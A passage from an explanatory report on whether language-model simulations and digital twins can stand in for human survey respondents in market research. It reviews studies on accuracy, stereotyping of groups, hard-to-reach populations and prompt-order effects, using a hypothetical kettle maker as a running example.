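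GPT-3.5 chose the later sum 22 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 16 per cent. The interest rate made no difference to GPT-3.5, which was no more likely to choose 27,000 tokens after a three-year wait than 1,157. GPT-4 did respond to interest, but in a version with US dollars its choices implied a discount rate of 119 per cent a year, compared with 4 to 30 per cent in studies of people. At that rate, a dollar in a year's time is worth 46 cents today. In Danish kroner the rate was 129 per cent, against 25 to 28 per cent among Danes.

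Saving £30 a year for three years would be worth about £56 today to a kettle buyer with a discount rate of 28 per cent, but only about £23 to one with GPT-4's rate. A simulated test would therefore probably underestimate the appeal of the kettle maker's savings headline.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before choosing raised the share of choices for the later reward to 34.5 per cent and lowered its discount rates, though the rates stayed above 100 per cent in many languages. Both models were more patient in languages that can describe the future in the present tense, such as German and Mandarin, and some studies have found the same pattern in people. But the ranking of languages by patience changed with the model and the prompt. Goli and Singh recommend using the models' stated reasons, such as the risk of waiting, as ideas to test on people.

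### From answers to actual purchases

Apart from the car trade-ins, these tests compare simulations with surveys, which are an imperfect guide to behaviour because respondents don't have to pay for what they say they would buy. Gui and Toubia cite Bedi and Reibstein, who argue that conjoint studies overstate the value of minor features by listing them beside major ones.

Still, human conjoint studies can predict real markets. Brand and colleagues based their pilot on a toothpaste and deodorant study whose estimates and market shares matched actual market outcomes. Both are cheap, familiar products that people buy often, so the match is probably better than a firm could expect for a folding kettle.

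A simulation could in principle match real purchases better than a survey does, because its training text includes people's accounts of what they bought. The economist John Horton argues that such text is closer to actual choices than to survey answers. Brand and colleagues are less sure, since people who post about their purchases are not a representative sample of buyers.

Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*, an article by the AI researcher and company founder Adriana Rocha, describes a test of six models against two years of grocery purchases by 2,500 American households. From those records, her team calculated 39 facts about each household's habits and had the models predict how the households would behave in 22 situations. The models did best on sensitivity to price and worst on how often people shop and how much they buy. Rocha suggests that models are better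 at imitating habits that people see as part of who they are, such as hunting for bargains. An average basket of $47.30 doesn't suggest any particular kind of person, and a model given that figure tended to describe a generic efficient shopper.

Adding personality scores to the purchase history made predictions worse for all six models. If a household always bought the same brands but its profile indicated openness to new experiences, the models tended to follow the profile. Rocha concludes that simulations are not good enough to forecast sales volume, market share or repeat purchases.

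The article gives no accuracy figure for the purchase test and no result for a human survey of the same households. The researchers also inferred some of the "real" behaviour. For example, one situation was about how a household would react if its supermarket moved everything around. The purchase records suggested that a household with fixed habits might switch stores, but nobody had observed its reaction to a rearranged shop.

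Agreement with a survey doesn't show how well a simulation predicts sales. In the Colgate study, simulated and human purchase intent had a correlation of 0.72. Suppose human purchase intent has a correlation of 0.6 with later sales. If the simulation is related to sales only through what it shares with the survey, its own correlation with sales is 0.43 (0.72 × 0.6). But the two correlations are consistent with any value from −0.12 to 0.99, so a simulation that matches a survey fairly well could predict sales much better or much worse than the survey does.

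The kettle maker can find out from its own records. Online shops often run A/B tests, which randomly show each visitor one of two versions of an advert and count the clicks or sales. The firm could take 20 past tests with a clear winner and have both a simulated panel and a human survey pick the better advert in each. If the survey is right 14 times and the simulation 13, one extra correct pick does not justify the survey's higher price. If the survey is right 18 times and the simulation 10, the simulation has done no better than chance.

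## Can they stand in for people who are hard to recruit?

The kettle maker has enough ordinary customers to test a simulated panel against its own sales. Suppose it wants to design a kettle for people with severe arthritis in their hands, or to start selling in Kenya. A simulated panel would be most tempting in cases like these, because real participants would take the longest to find and cost the most. But the firm would also have the least human data to check the panel against.

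### What simulation promises

MeasuringU's *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* lists access to people who are hard to find or very expensive to recruit as one attraction of simulation. Kinzinger and Hartmann say that rare demographic groups and senior decision-makers are especially difficult for ordinary market research. Hullman and colleagues cite researchers who hope to study elites and small minorities through simulation, and others who would simulate people from the past. Simulating children or patients also avoids having to obtain a parent's consent or question someone who is ill. In *Deus ex Machina*, Pinsky (2026) says vendors market synthetic users as a way to avoid finding people, paying them and possibly dealing with an ethics board.

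Kozlowski and Evans, whom Hullman and colleagues cite, suggest that if simulated answers match human ones in one setting, researchers may be able to use them in another where human data is hard or impossible to get. This assumes that the model simulates the second group about as accurately as the first, which is unlikely for many hard-to-reach groups. Viget's *Understanding the Opportunities and Risks with Synthetic Users in User Research* gives the example of people managing a rare disease. There is probably too little public text about them, so a model will give stereotyped answers.

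Text about a group can also mislead when outsiders wrote it. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) as finding that models misrepresent and flatten identity groups. Wang and colleagues argue that a model given an identity in its prompt tends to answer as outsiders imagine that group to be. This is likely partly because people seldom mention their own identity when they write about everyday things, whereas people writing about a group have to name it. A simulated woman with arthritis will probably complain that the kettle is heavy, which any designer could have guessed. A woman who has arthritis may have stopped lifting full kettles years ago and care more about whether she can open the lid with her wrist.

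### Accuracy group by group

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models answered as personas that described groups by sex, age, education, race, income and employment. Their answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

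Suppose 60 per cent of all adults and 52 per cent of unemployed adults like a product. A firm that assumed unemployed people liked it as much as adults overall would be wrong by 8 percentage points, and on Ratto's evidence a simulated group would usually be further off. Unemployed people are far easier to find than people with a rare disease, and models are trained on much more text about them, so errors for rare groups could well be larger.

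Digital twins have the same weakness. Smith (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of digital twins were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Kinzinger and Hartmann also cite industry benchmarks by Stromberg and colleagues in which accuracy fell as the target segment narrowed. The consulting firm BCG recommends simulated panels for low-risk decisions such as choosing names, but acknowledges that they can produce plausible results that overlook minority views.

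### Too little difference, or too much

Firms often care more about how a group differs from other customers than about the group's average answer. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether simulation understates or exaggerates these differences. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written article, compares the two studies.

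The research firm Nielsen Norman Group asked 604 technology and design professionals to name the field that turns insights about people's needs into product recommendations. In February 2026 it put the same question to 120 simulated professionals from a commercial platform called Synthetic Users. *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, which the firm published in October, reports that terms related to UX (user experience) were the most common answer in both groups, given by about 70 per cent of people and 84 per cent of simulated participants.

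According to Pipeline Mag, the people gave more than 50 different labels and the simulated participants about a dozen. Of the real product managers, 44 per cent used a UX term, compared with 93 per cent of the simulated ones. Real product managers were 26 points below the whole human sample, while simulated ones were 9 points above the whole simulated sample, so the simulated panel got the direction of the difference wrong as well as its size. This was a single question about vocabulary, and the platform sometimes reworded it, but it tested the kind of professional audience that companies pay heavily to reach.

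Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, posted in July, found instead that models exaggerated the differences between groups. They had four models answer as real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question they measured the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. A firm looking for the group with the strongest views would have chosen the wrong one in 50 per cent of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. A wrong choice matters little when the real groups hardly differ, but the firm could waste money on a campaign for a segment that doesn't exist.

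Models can overstate how closely people's answers follow their political views, and confidence in banks is one of the clearest examples. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political groups, from liberal to conservative. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in a model's answers.

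Chen and colleagues probably overstate how much simulation typically exaggerates gaps between groups. They measured simulated gaps on about 100 respondents per question but human gaps on the full surveys, and small groups differ more by chance. If half of all people agree with a statement, five random groups of 20 will typically show a gap of about 26 points between the highest and the lowest. But chance can't explain the bank result, because in a sample of 100 people split into seven groups, chance alone would make politics appear to explain only about 6 per cent of the variation.

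The close match to the overall American results came mostly from prompts in which Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer. The gap figures for Sonnet come from prompts that asked for one answer per person, which matched the overall results less well. Asking for probabilities still exaggerated the differences between groups, with group membership explaining too much of the variation.

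### How one habit causes both errors

Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation that fits both studies. Real people who share a profile disagree with one another, whereas a model tends to give its prediction of how a typical person with that profile would answer.

They tested this by simulating 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 28 countries. Each persona contained 31 facts about one real person, 21 of them about personal values. They compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change. The table splits the variation in the answers into the part that the persona facts predict and the part they don't, scaled so that the total for real people is 100.

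| Source of the answers | Predicted by the persona | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2 | 80.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 25.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8 | 14.7 | 61.5 |

Most of the variation among people is unrelated to the facts in the persona. The simulated answers varied less overall, but a much larger share of their variation followed the profile. Since variance grows with the square of a difference, differences between profiles were roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as large in the simulations as in reality. This estimate is better than Chen and colleagues' because Suchecki and Florès used the same 14,000 profiles for the simulated and real answers.

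The habit can also erase a difference. Suppose half the kettle maker's customers are under 40, and each simulated customer gives the most common answer in her age group.

| | Real, under 40 | Real, 40 and over | Simulated, under 40 | Simulated, 40 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the savings headline | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Wants automatic switch-off | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The gap on the headline grows from 20 points to 100, although the overall average stays at 50 per cent, and the gap on the switch-off disappears. The firm would be right that most people want the feature, but it would wrongly think that everybody does.

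The Nielsen Norman result, in which one popular label crowded out the rest, resembles the second row, and the bank result resembles the first. Suchecki and Florès found that the fact closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the answer, and a model may well connect banks with politics more readily than a job title with a choice of vocabulary. Ratto's results also fit, since the models erased differences in what groups reported about access to services and other experiences, but sharpened some differences by education, sex and race. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question, so a firm can't fix the problem by shrinking every simulated gap by a standard amount.

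### Buyers in other countries

The national differences a simulated panel shows depend heavily on how much information its personas contain. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 people per country with each of four open models. They used World Values Survey questions for six countries, including Kenya, and a personality test for three. They measured how far each country's simulated answers were from the average of all the countries, as a percentage of the same distance in human answers.

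| What the persona contained | Difference between countries (people = 100%) |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% |
| A one-line description expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| Detailed traits, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

These percentages make the errors look larger than they are, because the measure grows roughly with the square of the difference between countries. When Chae and colleagues made every real national difference 1.5 times as large, the measure rose to between 231 and 254 per cent. On that basis, models given only the country made countries about 1.4 to 2.2 times as different as they really are, and models given detailed personas made them about 0.4 to 0.8 times as different.

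The detailed personas still matched each country's answers best in seven of eight comparisons on one common measure. A panel that barely distinguishes Kenya from Germany can have a good average accuracy score, because real countries differ little compared with the errors that models make about all of them. On the values questions, giving all six countries identical answers would have added an error only 9 per cent as large as a typical simulation's. The simulated countries may be too similar partly because Chae and colleagues drew the detailed traits from a list that took no account of the country.

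Naming the country does help a model rank countries. Suchecki and Florès cite work by C. Wang (2026) in which naming it raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. They also cite a test on 67,201 people in 74 countries, in which models recovered most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural differences. Such results might help the kettle maker choose which countries to study first, but a correlation of 0.52 is too weak for choosing a price or a product for any one country.

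Media habits abroad are harder to simulate, because they change quickly. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports average errors of 14 to 19 percentage points against the Korea Media Panel Survey. The errors for the most overstated and most understated groups were nearly 50 points apart with Gemini and 35 points apart with the Korean model EXAONE. An advertiser comparing two such groups could see a large difference where none existed. Gemini's errors grew through the middle and older age bands for streaming services, short videos and social networks.

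The Korean panel also shows how children can drop out of a simulation unnoticed. The survey's youngest group was aged 10 to 19, but the simulated version represented that group only with 19-year-olds, so a toy or cereal company using it to study children would have seen only the answers of simulated adults. The mismatch accounted for about half of Gemini's apparent error on teenagers and a quarter of EXAONE's.

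### What the remedies achieve

More detailed information about each person improves accuracy. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Park and colleagues' interview-based twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey after adjustment for test-retest reliability, compared with 0.74 for demographic personas. But a firm has to interview people to build these twins, which it can't do if it can't find them. Pew's results also show that twins can still be less accurate for some groups.

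Removing the facts that lead to stereotypes is cheaper, but the model can rely on other facts instead. When Suchecki and Florès deleted the three facts that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question, the persona's influence fell by only about half. When they deleted only the most influential fact, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

Quirk's, a market research trade magazine, describes a "stereotype ceiling" beyond which more customer detail stops helping, and proposes training models on millions of survey answers instead. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a test of this idea by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned two open models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On experiments not in the training data, the models matched the distribution of human answers 12 and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o. These gains are averages and may not extend to rare groups,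 since surveys also include few people from them. Fine-tuning can also replace exaggeration with flattening, as it did with Brand and colleagues' laptop buyers.

The most dependable remedy is a small human sample from the group itself. Fifty real product managers would have been enough to show that the simulated figure of 93 per cent was wrong, since the margin of error around the true 44 per cent would be about 14 points. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for senior managers, 50 five-minute interviews would cost a company about $890. A sample of that size could not reliably distinguish a 5-point difference from a 15-point one. Adding simulated answers can make the estimate more precise, but Hullman and colleagues point out that the gain depends on how well the model approximates the people in question. A firm will therefore probably gain least from simulated answers for the groups that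 are hardest to recruit.

### The group's own voice

Some objections would remain even if simulated answers became more accurate. Viget argues that products already tend to ignore the perspectives of people who are harder to reach, and that simulated users make this worse: "If a group is worth designing for, it's worth designing with." Pinsky traces the problem to the personas that designers used before language models, which can leave some people out, reduce them to tokens or lose them in an average. A real participant can also say that the question is wrong, or that she doesn't want the product to exist. A simulated participant can produce the same words, but they wouldn't be an objection from anyone in the group.

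The best answer to this objection is that simulation can protect people's time and welfare without replacing them. If only 200 people in a country have a disease, testing a questionnaire on simulated participants first may catch some of its faults, so that researchers don't waste patients' goodwill on confusing questions. Researchers could also simulate studies that would be unethical to run with people, such as a repeat of the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, but they would have no new human results to check the simulation against.

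On Ratto's evidence, a firm with a general survey would do better to assume that the group gives the average answer than to simulate it, even if the firm would otherwise do no research on the group. That assumption is at least visibly a guess, whereas a page of fluent comments from simulated arthritis patients could persuade a design team that it had already consulted real ones. Eight one-hour conversations with real patients, at $60 each plus Prolific's fee, would cost the kettle maker about $690. That is too few conversations to estimate a market, but enough for a patient to mention a problem with the lid.

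## Can a digital twin answer for a particular person?

Interviews with real customers are expensive, so a firm that has paid for some would like to reuse them. With digital twins built from them, the kettle maker could ask what a customer would say about a new product without contacting her again. It could also ask a twin as many follow-up questions as it likes, while few customers would answer forty.

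Twins would also help with targeting. If the firm had a twin of each of its 25,000 registered customers, it could ask every twin about a quiet kettle at £90 and advertise the kettle only to the 5,000 customers whose twins were most interested. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that twins also allow a firm to define segments afterwards, so it could test an advert by age group and later regroup the same answers to look at tea drinkers who live alone.

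The firm can estimate how many people want a quiet kettle as long as the twins' answers are right on average. Choosing who gets the advert is much harder, because each twin must differ from the other twins in the way that its human counterpart differs from other people.

### Twins from interviews and from questionnaires

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins from interviews. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using a script by sociologists that covered topics from the participants' life stories to their views on policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

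The twins chose the same survey answer as their human counterparts 68.85 per cent of the time. People repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the twins a score of 0.85. Personas based on demographic facts scored 0.71. The 0.83 and 0.74 mentioned earlier come from a later revision. The twins still scored 0.79 after the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview transcript, so a firm may not need the full two hours.

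Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used questionnaires instead. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans were each paid $37 to complete four of them. The researchers kept 88 questions out of the twins' prompts, covering 16 classic experiments on how people make decisions and 40 choices about whether to buy a product at a given price. The fourth questionnaire repeated all 88 to measure how consistently people answered.

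The twins' accuracy was 71.72 per cent, about 88 per cent of people's consistency, which was 81.72 per cent. But random guessing was 59.17 per cent accurate, which is 72 per cent of human consistency.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues then invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. They included many new designs because earlier tests had relied mainly on well-known experiments, which may have been in a model's training text. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

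| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were 0.002 more accurate than the demographic personas, a difference that could easily be chance. Their correlation was clearly higher, but 0.197 is still weak, about the same as the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. (The correlation is above zero even with no persona because some studies showed people different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version.) The twins' averages differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error of a survey of ten people.

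Digital twins can rank people better than demographic personas do without predicting each person's answer more accurately. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people answer 2 and 4 on a 7-point scale, demographic personas answer 3 for both, and twins answer 3 and 5. Both simulations are off by one point per person, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.197 would improve the kettle maker's mailing list a little. Suppose the firm wants to reach the keenest fifth of its 25,000 customers, and that people's answers and the twins' both roughly follow bell curves. A random list of 5,000 would include about 1,000 of those customers, a list based on demographic personas about 1,300, and a list based on twins about 1,400. If the firm had to collect the answers needed to build the twins from scratch, at the $41 per person worked out earlier, it would pay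 about $1 million to reach 100 more keen customers than with the personas.

Peng and colleagues also tried the newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. A summary one-tenth as long as the full record of a person's answers worked about as well, so a firm could spend less on prompts.

To find out whether the model or the questionnaires were the problem, the researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program, on the same records and on real answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the questionnaires probably contain little information about how people would answer the new questions. XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people to match the correlation that the twins achieved without seeing any, which could matter to a firm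 with no data on a new question.

### Five ways the twins differed from people

Peng and colleagues call the largest problem insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins are too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer, on average, to the answers of the model with no persona (17.5 per cent of the scale away) than to those of the people they represented (25.2 per cent).

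The narrower spread makes extreme opinions look rarer than they are. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these data and found that the twins' answers typically had 63 per cent of the spread of the human answers. Suppose one customer in ten would pay £90 for the quiet kettle. If the twins had the right average but only 63 per cent of the spread, about one twin in fifty would pay that much, and the firm might drop a product with a healthy market.

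Where the twins departed from the basic model, they tended towards demographic stereotypes. Their answers differed from those of the demographic personas by 13.2 per cent of the scale, less than from those of their human counterparts. The twins of two retired women in Leeds could give much the same answers about gadgets even if the women had completely different attitudes and the firm's records showed it.

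The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so they are likely to be less accurate for a discount retailer's customers than for a private bank's.

The twins' ideological bias included a more favourable attitude to technology. Their answers were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than people's were, and they rated online targeting as less intrusive on their privacy. An advertiser testing personalised adverts on twins would probably underestimate how many customers find the adverts creepy.

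Finally, the twins were hyper-rational: their answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they represented. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 per cent of twins gave the correct answer, 54. People also tend to stick with options a company has preselected for them, such as a green energy tariff. The twins in the 19 studies showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the published result was in the model's training text. This is a concern for a kettle maker testing a pre-ticked box for an extended warranty, because its checkout page will not be in that text.

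### What accuracy scores hide

Ahn and colleagues explain how twins can be fairly accurate and still reveal almost nothing about a particular person. They divide each answer into three parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{item mean} + \text{stable deviation} + \text{noise}$$

The item mean is the average human answer to the question. The stable deviation is how far the person's own view lies from that average, and the noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as mood.

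In this invented example, four customers rate how much they want a quiet kettle, from 0 to 10.

| Customer | Item mean | Stable deviation | Noise | Her answer | Her twin's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | +2 | +2 | 10 | 7 |
| Beth | 6 | +2 | −2 | 6 | 7 |
| Carol | 6 | −2 | +1 | 5 | 6 |
| Dora | 6 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 7 |

The twins' answers are off by 2.25 points on average, so their accuracy is 77.5 per cent. But Dora, who wants the kettle least, has a twin that gives the same answer as the twin of Ana, who wants it most. The squared correlation between the twins' answers and the women's is 0.05, so the twins account for only 5 per cent of the variance in the women's answers.

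A firm that predicted 6 for every woman would be 80 per cent accurate without knowing anything about any of them. A firm that knew each woman's stable view exactly would predict 8, 8, 4 and 4, but would be only 85 per cent accurate because nobody can predict the noise. Most of the accuracy score comes from knowing the average answer, so twins can score well while being nearly useless for deciding who should get the advert.

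Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart, to separate stable views from noise. Stable views accounted for 61.2 per cent of the variation around the item means, and noise for the other 38.8 per cent. The twins' predictions accounted for 5.28 per cent, about a twelfth of what a perfect predictor could achieve. In the 19 new studies, the figure was 4.44 per cent. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned those predictions to the wrong people, the figure fell almost to zero, so the twins did contain some information about the individuals they represented.

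In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the item mean for everyone was more accurate than using the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points. The datasets included the American election data that Argyle and colleagues used for the first silicon samples. In a close reconstruction of the original calculation for Twin-2K-500, the item mean reached 92.6 per cent of human consistency and the twins reached 89.0 per cent.

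This baseline has an advantage over the twins because it requires asking real people the question first, while a twin can answer a question that nobody has asked before. But asking 50 people costs about $72 at the Prolific rate and gives the firm a reasonable estimate of the average without twins. The firm would still need to know which customers differ from the average, and the twins were weak at identifying them.

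The reason may be that most of the differences between people were specific to the question. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, but this general tendency accounted for only 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The other 54.8 came from differences on particular questions, as when a woman loves quiet appliances but doesn't care what colour they are. The twins captured about a third of the general tendency and a tenth of the question-specific differences. They did much better on ten questions about support for government policies than on the rest, probably because the questionnaires had asked about politics.

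The twins also seem not to use all the information they are given. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the same records and on other participants' answers to each question, and it accounted for 15.35 per cent of the variation in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times as much as the twins did. A person's own earlier answer to the same question was a far better predictor than either, and recovered 58 per cent of the question-specific differences. If the kettle maker wants to know which customers would like a quiet kettle, it would learn more about those who reply by emailing them that one question than by using twins built from 500 other answers each.

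Fine-tuning can make twins' answers vary more like people's while making the twins worse at representing individuals. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of the twins' answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But according to Ahn and colleagues, the twins then captured less than half as much of the question-specific differences between participants as before. Too often, the twins gave extreme answers for people who had not given them.

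### Better results from a German panel

Kinzinger and Hartmann obtained much stronger results with data from the German Socio-Economic Panel. They built twins of 500 people and tested the twins on 183 questions left out of the prompts. They tried 60 combinations of model, prompt format, amount of information and reasoning.

Google's Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8 per cent, and a correlation of 0.502. The best correlation was 0.590, from the Chinese model Qwen 3, which was 76.7 per cent accurate. That correlation is three times the one in the 19 Columbia studies. If the kettle maker's twins reached 0.590, about 2,450 of the 5,000 customers on its list would belong to the keenest fifth.

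Kinzinger and Hartmann did not compare their accuracy figure with that of the item mean, which might do as well or better. They did compare Qwen with and without a persona. In the same set-up, its accuracy was 65 to 66 per cent with no persona and 76.2 per cent with the full record. The average or most common human answer would probably beat the model with no persona, because it comes from real answers to the same questions. Measured against that answer, the full record's lead of nearly 11 points would shrink by an unknown amount. In the Columbia data, the item mean beat even the full twins.

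The correlation result would still hold. Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated it separately for each question, and a baseline that gives everybody the same answer can't rank people, so its correlation is zero. The record also clearly mattered, since Qwen's correlation was only 0.299 when its prompt contained just the 38 basic demographic facts.

The result may not carry over to consumer products such as kettles. The test questions were a random fifth of the same questionnaire, and more than half concerned work, housing or migration. Facts of this kind depend on one another, so a model can work out that a retired person is unlikely to report a long commute without any insight into her tastes. Fewer than 4 per cent of the test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann acknowledge that the panel's questions aren't directly comparable with the questions about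 brands and choices used in consumer research. The best of 60 combinations will also look slightly better than it is, because some of its lead is due to chance.

Their practical advice may apply more widely than their scores. For every model, twins built from the full set of original questions and answers were more accurate than twins built from a written summary. One participant had chosen the lowest of six points, "does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary included only that she does not get annoyed, not how strongly she rejected the statement. However, the full record used almost three times as many tokens as the summary, and a random three-quarters of the questions gave most of the benefit.

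### Twins that beat the most common answer

The strongest evidence for twins comes from a 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original participants' interviews, survey answers or both, and added a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone. They also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which partly answers Peng and colleagues' criticism that outsiders couldn't tell how separate the survey and interview were.

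The last column of the table shows how far each method gets from the baseline towards people's own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Progress from baseline to human consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

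The interviews gave the model a lot of information about individuals, while demographic facts gave it almost none. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5, as the original paper does, would give the best twins a score of 92 per cent. The 67 per cent in the table is a fairer measure of how well they represent a particular person, and it is still impressive.

These twins also reversed one of the distortions Peng and colleagues had found. They agreed with their own human counterparts 73 per cent of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64 per cent. The spread of their answers was 87 per cent as wide as that of the human answers, compared with 70 per cent for demographic personas.

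The new model probably explains little of this, since GPT-4o had already matched 68.85 per cent of answers using interviews alone. The similarity between the information the twins were given and the questions they were asked probably matters more. The researchers gave the combined twins a person's other answers from the same survey, removing only the questions they were about to ask. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

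In the money games, participants decided how much to share with or entrust to a stranger, and no twin predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. Twins built from interviews and surveys tracked the differences between players less well than demographic personas did. Park and colleagues attribute this to the twins' hyper-rationality, which the extra information did not reduce. Purchases also involve real money, so a firm should be more cautious about trusting a twin's shopping decisions than its opinions.

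Park and colleagues have a commercial interest in the result. Three of them co-founded the company Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. The interviews remain private, so other researchers can't rebuild the twins.

Other work is less favourable. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 studies from the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins could reproduce average effects but contained little information about which people differed from the average, and the typical correlation was only 0.028 by Ahn and colleagues' account. In a further study on politics, where party membership should have made people easier to predict, newer models and fuller records improved some results, but not reliably. *Large Language Models as Digital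 Twins* (2026) reports that, on personality, many models stayed close to the population average even when they had text by the person. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits.

One response is to build a twin for a single kind of question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) presents a method that specifies which of a person's survey answers should affect a prediction, in what situation and in which direction. The method was tested on the Twin-2K-500 pricing questions, using 30 people and 20 products that were new to the system. The paper claims only that the method carries over to new people and products within that pricing task. That might be enough for the kettle maker, because a twin that draws on a customer's attitude to spending could help to set a price even if it could not predict whether she wants a quiet kettle.

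## Why do the answers change with the prompt, the model and the training data?

If the kettle maker's simulated panel prefers the savings headline, customers may prefer it too. But the panel may also have preferred it because it came first in the prompt, because the firm had just switched to a new model, or because the model's training text described a similar experiment.

### Order, labels and wording

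Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured the effect of prompt layout by showing GPT-4 three sets of five items, such as countries, and asking whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. They had drawn the sets at random, so a model that used only their contents would choose the second and the third about equally often.

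In one study, researchers wrote each of 180 questions in 32 ways, which made 5,760 prompts. They labelled the options with letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *), put the labels and the sets each in two orders, asked which set was "closer" or "farther", and either did or did not ask for an explanation. GPT-4 chose the first option 63 per cent of the time and chose B over C 74 per cent of the time.

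| GPT-4's choices | Letters as labels | Symbols as labels |
|---|---|---|
| First option listed | 54% | 73% |
| Favoured label | 74% (B over C) | 54% (% over *) |

Labelling the options with symbols nearly removed the preference for a particular label but made the preference for the first option much stronger. Kinzinger and Hartmann's paper mistakenly reverses these two effects. GPT-4 did worst with the layout that most users would probably choose, in which the sets were labelled A, B and C in that order and GPT-4 was asked which was closer. It then picked B 92 per cent of the time. The open model Llama 3.1 picked one option 99 per cent of the time in its own worst layout.

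People also respond to order, tending to favour early options in a printed list and late ones in a list read aloud. Brucks and Toubia did not give their task to people, so the sizes of the two effects cannot be compared directly, but a human order effect that turned an even split into 92 to 8 would be extraordinary. People also differ in how carefully they read, whereas every call to a model has the same tendency, so a larger simulated sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

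If simulated shoppers choose the savings headline 70 per cent of the time when it comes first and 44 per cent when it comes second, the best estimate of its support is the average, 57 per cent. A firm that tried only one order would report either a clear win or a narrow defeat. Showing each participant a single advert avoids this problem, but conjoint studies ask people to choose between products shown side by side.

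Asking GPT-4 to explain its choice reduced its preference for the first option from 68 to 58 per cent. Telling it that the order was random made almost no difference, and in Llama 3.1 the same sentence produced a strong preference for the second option. Disclosing the randomisation had improved simulated demand curves, where a new price also changed the model's guesses about the shop and the shopper, but it doesn't correct for the order of the options.

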